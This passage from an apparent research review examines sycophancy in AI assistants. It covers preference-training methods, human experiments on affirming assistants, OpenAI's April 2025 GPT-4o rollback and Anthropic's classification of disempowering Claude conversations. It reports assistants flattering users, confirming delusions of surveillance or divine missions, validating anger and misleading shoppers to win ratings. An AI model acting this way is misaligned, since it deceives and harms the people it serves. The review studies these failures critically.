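Liang and colleagues trained without human feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to simulate the shoppers, their ratings and the outcomes. They then recruited 200 people for ten shopping tasks. Half used a version of Llama 3 8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, participants rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

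| Ratings used in training | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Average score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants scored about the same on the first rating, but on the other three measures, people did much better with the assistant trained on hindsight ratings.

The study's design favours this result. Only the assistant could see the products' features, so participants had no way to catch a false claim. They also received their requirements from the researchers, chose from a short list of questions and spent no money of their own. A shopper who can open the product page should be harder to mislead, but an agent that buys for her might never show her the page.

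### Discounting judgements that look biased

Another repair keeps immediate judgements but gives some of them less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model by a factor β. This β measures how reliably the rater picks the better answer, so it isn't the β that limits how far training moves the assistant. Developers usually give every comparison the same β. In this method, a language model estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and β follows from that:

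β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. With invented settings of θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a comparison with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. At the start of training, when the two answers have equal rewards, a comparison moves them in proportion to β. The trusted comparison therefore counts about 55 times as much as the doubtful one, so one careful rater can outweigh three who fell for the bias.

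The main experiment used about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases. Each training pair contained a correct answer and a biased one, and the researchers marked the biased one as preferred in three quarters of the pairs. Before this training, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β of 1 reduced that to 1.8%, while training with the adjustable β raised it to 67.6%.

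The effect is large, but the experiment involved no people. The researchers invented the raters' errors and knew the right answer to every question. The method also depends on how well a language model can detect bias. The trained model did over 80 points better than with a fixed β on the 21 biases that the detector recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but at most 1 point better on the four where the detector was close to guessing. If every rater has the same bias, the method has no better judgements to favour.

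The paper raises the risk of paternalism but responds that the method reinterprets preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. This defense is stronger for mistakes in probability than for kindness or caution.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Even a well-informed rater can misjudge a reply seen on its own. Suppose someone asks for help with an article, and one assistant writes a full draft while another asks what tone she wants. The draft looks more helpful at that point, but the question may lead to a better article. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reply based on the conversation that follows.

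To score a reply, they have GPT-4o-mini play a user with a particular goal and continue the conversation for a few turns. They do this several times and average the scores of the resulting conversations:

score = task result − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

The task result compares the final product with a reference answer. The middle term penalises text that the user has to read or write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

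Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. With simulated users, task results improved by an average of 18.5% in relative terms, but the absolute gains were modest. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%. Interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in document editing, but the training had rewarded it directly.

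The trial with people is better evidence. Wu and colleagues asked 201 crowdworkers to write documents with an assistant. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used ordinarily trained assistants. Participants said the ordinary assistants passively agreed with them, while CollabLLM asked useful questions. So users don't necessarily prefer the more compliant assistant after working with it for a whole task. The satisfaction and time figures don't show whether the documents were better.

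### Agents that learn when to ask

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, apply a similar idea to agents with tools, one of which is asking the user a question. The agents work on software problems or search documents. The researchers made each request vague and gave a simulated user the full version, along with a preference about how to interact, such as wanting all questions at the beginning.

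The reward has three parts. Productivity is success at the task. For proactivity, the agent gains 0.05 if the user can answer all its questions from the full request. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to do work, such as reading the code. For personalisation, it gains 0.05 for following the user's preference and loses points for violating it.

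Sun and colleagues trained the same 36-billion-parameter model with different parts of this reward. The table gives results for finding the functions in a program that need fixing. The F1 score penalises both missed functions and wrong ones.

| Training reward | Functions found (F1) | Sessions with low user effort | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
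| Productivity only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| All three parts | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on task success alone made the agent better at the task and worse at respecting the user's wishes. Adding the other two rewards fixed this and barely lowered the task score. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could therefore weaken considerate behavior learned in an earlier training stage.

The agent trained on all three rewards also did better at repairing whole programs from vague requests, solving about 36% instead of 29%. With precise requests, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

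Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience try three agents on 100 repair tasks, for 300 sessions in all. The starting model received an average overall score of 3.45 and resolved 70% of the problems, the trained agent received 3.75 and resolved 71%, and GPT-5 received 3.79 and resolved 85%. The training therefore raised satisfaction without solving noticeably more problems. GPT-5 solved far more than the trained agent but scored only 0.04 higher, even though participants could look up the correct fix. People seem to value being consulted, but they might not rate the two agents so similarly after living with the unfixed bugs.

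The study also shows where simulated users can mislead. In training, the agent rarely asked questions that required much effort, but with real people it asked more such questions than the other two agents did. Most participants thought it asked about the right number of questions, but some complained that they were generic or excessive. The 300 ratings carry less information than ratings from 300 people would, because each participant completed about nine sessions on average.

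### Who judges, when and with what knowledge

| Study | Judge during training | Time of judgement | What the judge knows | Outcomes measured with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Reward model trained on paid raters' choices | After one reply | The prompt and the replies | Raters' preference |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models trained on people's judgements, or two easy tests | After one reply | The reply, or whether it passes the tests | Approval and accuracy of 45 evaluators |
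| Ibrahim and colleagues | None (the model imitates warm replies) | – | – | None (accuracy on test questions only) |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated shopper | After the simulated outcome | Whether the purchase was suitable | Ratings, purchase scores and regret of 200 people |
| *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* | Simulated raters, weighted by a language model | After one comparison | The question and the answers | None |
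| Wu and colleagues | Reference answer and a language model | After several simulated turns | The user's goal | Satisfaction and time of 201 people |
| Sun and colleagues | Task checker and simulated user | After the session | The full request and the user's preference | Satisfaction of 33 people and problems resolved |

Giving raters more time is probably not enough. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models learned from people who had judged arguments with no time limit, and approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. The more promising signals come from judges who know something the assistant can't talk them out of, such as the outcome of a purchase or the user's original goal. All such judges in these studies were simulated. Real people who supplied judgements saw only the answer, and no study trained an assistant on real users' judgements made after they knew the outcome.

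The trials with people also made different comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues compared models before and after preference training, so their results are evidence about whether that training helped. Liang and colleagues' participants used one of two preference-trained assistants and never the original model. They did better with the assistant trained on hindsight ratings than with the one trained on immediate ratings, but the trial can't show whether they would have been better off with no preference training. Only the simulations address that question. As training on immediate ratings went on, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction kept rising while their purchase scores fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing.

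## What experiments with people show about agreeable assistants

To test how agreeableness affects users without retraining a model, researchers instruct one copy of a chat model to side with its users and another copy not to, then randomly assign people to one of the two. These experiments test whether a bias changes the interaction and whether the change is good for the user, but not whether preference training produced the bias. The assistants studied here give advice in chat and use no tools. People usually prefer an assistant that sides with them to one that criticises them, and they are less inclined to apologise after a quarrel if they have used the one that sides with them. How much harm this does depends heavily on what they would have used instead.

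### Changing one trait at a time

When researchers compare an agreeable assistant with another, they try to give both the same instructions on tone and format, and vary only the position they take. Suppose a woman promised to help her brother move house, then stayed home because she was tired. One assistant tells her she was right to rest, and the other describes how the day may have looked to each of them. If the first also writes longer and friendlier replies, she might rate it higher for its length or tone rather than its support.

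They also check that the difference came through, because models tend to agree with users even without instructions to do so. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, needed two steps to build a neutral assistant. GPT-4o first wrote a reply with no instruction about whose side to take, and a second pass removed any validating language that remained. For a third, challenging version, they added a hidden exchange in which the user asks the model to point out flaws in her reasoning. In the longest of their studies, participants rated how much their assistant had validated and challenged them. (Three of this team also ran the experiment on training models for warmth.)

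The measured effect of an agreeable assistant can depend on the comparison group. In an invented example, people who have let a brother down rate their willingness to apologise at 4.0 out of 7 if they talk to no assistant, 3.8 if they talk to one that sides with them, and 4.8 if they talk to one that criticises them. In an experiment with only the two assistants, willingness would be one point lower with the agreeable one. But compared with no assistant, the agreeable one lowers willingness by only 0.2 points, and the other 0.8 comes from the critical assistant raising it.

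Besides ratings, good experiments record what people believe, intend or choose afterwards. Researchers often preregister these studies, publishing the main outcomes they will measure and their planned analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to present a chance finding as the one they were looking for.

### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what users had done. On average, the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in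 the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action. On the 3,027 advice questions, a typical model gave 885 such replies, less than a third, so the gap does not describe how models answered most of the questions.

According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued in a letter to *Science* that the human baseline, drawn from online comments and expert answers, may not reflect ordinary social life, in which people are probably sycophantic too. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single baseline is right, because people use assistants as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as impartial, and got similar results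 with crowdworkers as judges. This answers Meng's objection well for users who want an outside opinion, but those who want a friend's support might expect more agreement, and nobody knows how the models compare with friends.

The experiments with participants depend less on this baseline, because they compare two kinds of reply. All three were preregistered, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from Reddit. They read a reply that endorsed or criticised their actions, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an affirming or critical assistant for eight turns. The table gives the average rating after affirmation minus the average after criticism, on seven-point scales.

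| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The messages participants wrote are closer to actual behaviour than their ratings are. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after criticism and 50% after affirmation. In an exploratory analysis, the affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

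Participants still rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the affirming assistant more and said they were more likely to use it again. A warm tone did not significantly change how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants trusted a reply more if they believed a person had written it, but affirmation influenced them just as much when they believed it came from an AI. Affirmation had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often called the affirming assistant "objective" or "fair" when it was only echoing them.

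Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, as in the invented example, the results can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from criticism. In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict judged who was at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, so a weaker urge to do so isn't a loss for them. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence of harm because Reddit users had judged the participant's side to be wrong, but no participant had a real relationship at stake.

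### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, using their neutral assistant as the main comparison. In the first, 228 people said they wanted much more emotional support, and more validation of their strengths, from someone close to them than from an AI. They wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the affirming or the neutral assistant. People rated the affirming assistant higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), but there was no significant difference in ratings of informational support (d = 0.07).

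A single conversation also slightly changed what people expected from other people. In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice. Those who had talked to the affirming assistant expected to need a little more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest used no assistant. The table compares the affirming group with the neutral one. A positive d means the affirming group scored higher.

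| Outcome | d | Statistically significant | Primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards the AI over close friends and family for advice | 0.19 | Yes | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No | Yes |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | −0.20 | Yes | No |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No | No |

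The drop in social satisfaction attracted the most attention, but it deserves less weight than the primary outcomes because Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered it as exploratory. Three of their four primary outcomes showed no effect. The difference in satisfaction was also small, at 5.51 for the affirming group and 5.70 for the neutral group on a seven-point scale. If the scores followed bell curves, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the affirming group about 56% of the time. The trial can't show whether either group was less satisfied than it would have been without AI, because the group without an assistant didn't fill in the weekly surveys that covered satisfaction.

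Ibrahim and colleagues respond that small effects can matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. That is true if the effects are real and lasting. The trial could exaggerate them, because it used topics on which affirmation might be unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. It could also understate them, because its assistants had no access to earlier conversations, while many commercial assistants now do.

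They suggest that the affirming assistant lowered satisfaction by competing with friends and family. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the affirming group. Statistically, this smaller gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not randomize the size of the gap, and people who were already unhappy with their friends would also feel less understood by them.

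The same team ran a further study with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had used the affirming assistant blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes in the quarrel experiments, so the studies don't contradict each other. But this result makes it more likely that some of the difference they found came from the critical replies.

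### When the assistant has something to add

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report the strongest evidence against the view that agreeable assistants distort choices. Their 1,500 participants each made 10 of 30 decisions, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary assistant, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

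The main measure was the gap between the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that, without an assistant, people who lean towards giving little give $2 on average and those who lean towards giving a lot give $5, a gap of $3. The gap would grow if an assistant pushed people further the way they already leaned, and would shrink to $2 if the two groups gave $2.50 and $4.50 after talking to it.

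The ordinary assistant made 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it narrowed the gap between people by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The gap narrowed significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in one. The more sycophantic assistant narrowed it less, but didn't leave people significantly further apart than deciding alone did. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the ordinary assistant would widen the gap.

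Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a one-sided reply usually contains something the user hadn't considered. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, which is a benefit. In tasks without one, a narrower gap isn't necessarily good, since someone who wants to give $2 gains nothing from giving $2.50. The evidence of benefit in those tasks is that people felt more confident in their decisions, but they might also feel that way if the assistant merely reassured them.

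They criticise Cheng and colleagues for comparing an affirming assistant with a disapproving one instead of with no assistant. This is fair, but the tasks also differ. An assistant can explain how an investment works to someone who has never thought about it, but in the quarrel over moving house it knows only what the sister tells it. Repeating the live-chat experiment with a group that talks to no assistant would show whether the comparison or the task accounts for the different results.

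The benefits and harms of an assistant's wording are also hard to separate in medicine. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* asked 162 people who reported medical training or experience to answer licensing-exam questions, read a model's analysis and answer again. Across 939 answers, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but an average of 2.81% of answers changed from right to wrong. One participant changed a correct answer about earwax after the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss, although the patient in the question reported hearing well.

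Wording may have contributed to such mistakes, but the experiment can't isolate its effect because the analyses also differed in their facts and sometimes recommended a wrong answer. Also, no one answered a second time without an analysis, so some people may have changed their answers just because they reconsidered.

The paper held the facts constant only in a test with simulated readers. One language model played a reader who reasons by the rules of probability, and another played a reader with human biases. When Llama 3.1 8B put the facts into words, the biased reader was 74.0% accurate and the rational reader 80.1%. With the five larger models, the two readers were within a percentage point of each other. The study doesn't establish that wording alone changed real clinicians' decisions, and it gives little reason to expect a large effect from the wording of stronger models.

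### How much agreement people want

In their fifth study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled affirming, neutral and challenging assistants for three turns each. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

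But people don't always rate a more agreeable assistant higher. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned 200 people to each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, another put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. Participants gave the ordinary and sycophantic versions similar ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust. They rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one, by 0.78 points for respect and 0.64 for satisfaction on five-point scales.

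In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions of the assistant for feedback on emails they had written. The emails improved by about 0.3 points out of 5, and their final quality didn't differ significantly between the assistant versions. An AI grader scored the emails, and the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version for being blunt.

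These results are consistent if ordinary assistants already agree with people about as much as people like. Making such an assistant more critical would then lower its approval, while making it more flattering would not raise it. Cheng and colleagues warn that developers have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, and Conlon and Schwardmann argue that developers have little reason to increase it. If both are right, training an agent on ratings might produce a level of agreement that pleases users, whether or not that level serves them best.

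### From instructions to training

Cheng and colleagues' experiments varied the replies people received, through instructions or prepared texts, but not how the model was trained. The results apply to an assistant that became agreeable through training only if it agrees in much the same way. Meng's letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, therefore overstates the findings when it credits Cheng and colleagues with showing that "model alignment strategies" affect how users behave.

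Some evidence suggests that the amount of agreement was realistic. In the live chats, the affirming assistant endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models and found that their ordinary assistant was about as sycophantic as the average. But an assistant instructed to agree probably does so with all users, while one that learned to agree in training may do so mainly with users who sound confident. The two could therefore affect different people, even if they agree equally often on average.

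Only the clinical study lets us compare stages of training by their effect on human readers. Participants changed 6.6% of their answers from right to wrong after reading analyses from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, and 3.2% after reading analyses from the version that also had preference training. But changes from wrong to right also fell, from 15.1% to 10.1%, so participants mostly changed fewer answers of either kind with the preference-trained version. The study collected about 117 answers per model on average, so the difference in harmful changes is only a few answers.

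### Whether feeling understood counts as quality

The three-week trial can be read as good news, because people felt understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. Comforting a user serves her if she wants comfort and is still glad of it on reflection. Meng, quoted by Simanaitis, makes the related point that reducing sycophancy could also reduce the empathy that users perceive.

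Feeling understood can also ease loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, largely because users felt heard. Talking to a human stranger helped about as much. In another experiment, texting a human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion did, although the human pairs had first met in person. These findings support treating feeling heard as a benefit in itself, but they don't show that a companion has to agree with users to make them feel heard.

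Ibrahim and colleagues reply that feeling understood by other people is usually associated with further benefits, such as intellectual humility, and that they didn't find these benefits in their trial. Mood over the three weeks also didn't differ between the affirming group and the other two groups with assistants. These results are a reason not to treat feeling understood as a sign of wider well-being, though the feeling could still have value without lasting effects.

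A more serious objection is that people can feel understood without being understood. If the brother described the same day to an affirming assistant, it might well tell him that he was right to be angry. When Naveed and Fain gave their models both sides of the same conflicts, the ordinary version told both parties that they weren't in the wrong in 25% of cases, and the most sycophantic version did so in 63%. A user who learned this would probably value the support less, because her comfort depends partly on a possibly false belief that the assistant has weighed her case.

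The trade-off is less severe if people can feel understood without the endorsement. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone didn't make people more certain that they were right, which is encouraging. Ibrahim and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because the affirming assistant provided more emotional support even though all the assistants had the same instructions on tone. But they had removed validating language from their neutral assistant, possibly including simple acknowledgements of how the user felt. An assistant could tell the woman that it makes sense she was exhausted, then ask how her brother managed the move without her. None of these experiments tested that kind of reply on its own.

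A test would need to separate acknowledging feelings from endorsing actions, and to score how understood people feel separately from the quality of the advice. If acknowledgement alone provided most of the comfort, developers could drop the endorsement without users losing much. If it didn't, they would have to decide how much comfort justifies a missed apology. Asking the woman for her own view after she next sees her brother would help settle that.

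## What ratings and logs from deployed assistants show

Experiments on agreeable assistants have involved a few thousand people at most. Developers can observe millions of people using assistants for their own problems, but they seldom learn what happened afterwards. User ratings and conversation logs suggest that people often approve of replies that flatter them or make decisions for them. This evidence comes from chat assistants, not agents with tools, and it doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of the rest of post-training.

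### What a developer can observe

A developer has five main ways to learn how an assistant is doing in use, and each leaves somebody or something out.

| Signal | What it records | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Approval of an exchange | Users with no strong reaction, and the later views of those who clicked at once |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two replies a user prefers | Users who skip the choice, and anything that follows the reply |
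| Return visits | How often people come back | People who left, and their reasons |
| A/B test | How ratings, choices or usage differ between two versions | Effects that are rare or take longer than the test |
| Classified transcripts | What the user and the assistant wrote | Whatever the user did next and never mentioned |

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of the assistant, so it can show that a new version changed what users did. But any flaw in the measure also affects the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as the measures in the company's A/B tests.

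The percentage of ratings that are thumbs up depends on which users click as well as on how users feel. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs up and 10% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs down, the developer gets 9 ups and 10 downs, or 47% positive. If the next version opens with a compliment that raises the share of satisfied users who click to 2%, the positive rate rises to 64%, although the number of satisfied users hasn't changed. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, warns that its own thumbs data probably contain too many conversations that were unusually helpful or unusually bad.

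Return visits are harder to interpret. Someone may come back every day because the advice is good or because she now wants reassurance before every decision. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had concealed features that made ChatGPT flattering in order to keep people on the platform. Whether or not the claim is true, more use isn't by itself evidence of benefit. A user's absence is ambiguous too. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmarks* that 82.4% of the keen users they surveyed used two or more assistants, so a user who disappears from one developer's logs may just be using another company's model.

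### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of these signals is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each time testing many small post-training changes separately and then combining them into one model. The changes in this update involved user feedback, the assistant's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards OpenAI already used in reinforcement learning.

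The combined model generally did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts before release. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their worries were more about tone and style, and they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

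OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

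OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities. In a longer account on 2 May, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, offer an optional early trial of some updates, and block releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. Neither account explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction.

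OpenAI says that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. The earlier formula for ideal preference training shows how a secondary signal could increase sycophancy. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.30 higher than agreement, while the thumbs reward scores agreement 0.50 higher. Suppose also that the assistant starts out equally likely to agree or correct, and that β is 0.1. Trained on the main reward alone, it ends up agreeing 5% of the time. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the total weight, it agrees 20% of the time. At 40%, agreement scores higher overall by 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.02, and the assistant agrees 55% of the time. These weights are invented, since OpenAI's accounts give none.

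OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the evidence can do little to confirm it. Several changes shipped together, and neither account compares models trained with and without each one. Testing every combination of the three changes OpenAI names would require eight models. OpenAI had tested the changes one at a time, and each looked beneficial, but such tests can miss a problem that arises only when the changes are combined.

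OpenAI's usual training already rewarded replies that users like, so the episode also isn't a comparison with an assistant that had no preference training. It does show that an A/B test can favour a version that the developer withdraws within days. Using the judgements of real users rather than paid raters didn't prevent the problem and may have made it worse. OpenAI published no measurements of how users' decisions turned out during those few days.

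### Looking for harm in 1.5 million conversations

A developer can also look for harm in the conversations themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. (Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in five assistants, and both he and McCain list Anthropic as their affiliation.)

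In Anthropic's study, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads to one of these outcomes. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks whether her partner is being manipulative. The assistant might confirm her suspicion without question, which is potential reality distortion. It might tell her to put self-protection ahead of communication, which could distort her value judgements. Or it might write a confrontational message that she sends unchanged and later regrets, which is action distortion.

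One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild reality distortion, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates:

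| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The most common severe form, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%), as did about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. A developer whose assistant mostly writes code would therefore see a low average across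 all users, even if the risk was higher in personal conversations.

Sycophancy was the most common cause of reality distortion, and outright fabrication was rare. In the severe cases, the assistant agreed with people who believed they were under surveillance or had a divine mission, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and these people built on each confirmation. People who wanted moral verdicts or ready-made messages mostly asked for them directly and rarely pushed back.

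These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones. Small errors can also distort the rates for rare categories. If the classifier wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported rate. Undercounting is also likely, since the first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

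Even if the rates are accurate, an ordinary A/B test could easily miss a change in them. With 10,000 conversations per version, a developer should expect about eight cases of severe reality distortion. If a new version doubled the rate, there would be about 15, and the difference could well be due to chance. So few cases would hardly affect the average rating, even if every affected user complained.

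### Approval before and after regret

To find out whether users like such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared each group's share of thumbs-ups with the baseline share across all rated conversations. They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

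| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Some users sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted, then came back and wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Most of those who adopted a false belief and acted on it still believed it afterward, and some thanked the assistant. A developer who waits for complaints will therefore hear from the first group but hardly ever from the second.

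The difference in ratings between potential and actual harm is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier relied partly on what users said about the assistant. It counted regret as a sign of action distortion, and users who write that they regret following the advice will probably click thumbs down. It also counted "You've opened my eyes" as a sign of reality distortion, and users who write that will probably click thumbs up. The low ratings confirm that users who express regret are unhappy, but they don't measure how many users came to regret the advice, since most never return to say so.

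A similar problem affects the high ratings users gave to conversations with potential for harm. One of the study's examples of severe potential for value judgement distortion is "I only trust your ethical guidance", and a person who writes that may approve of almost any reply. The pattern held in every topic area, so differences in user satisfaction between areas don't fully explain it. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that returned the decision to them. The randomised experiments on affirmation are better evidence that the replies themselves lead users to approve.

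Thumbs ratings affect a model's behaviour only if developers train on them, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies, and picked the ones that the reward model scored highest. Picking from more replies didn't much change the share that were disempowering. This suggests that the reward model didn't favour disempowering replies as strongly as the thumbs data would imply, but that training a model to score highly on it wouldn't have removed the problem either.

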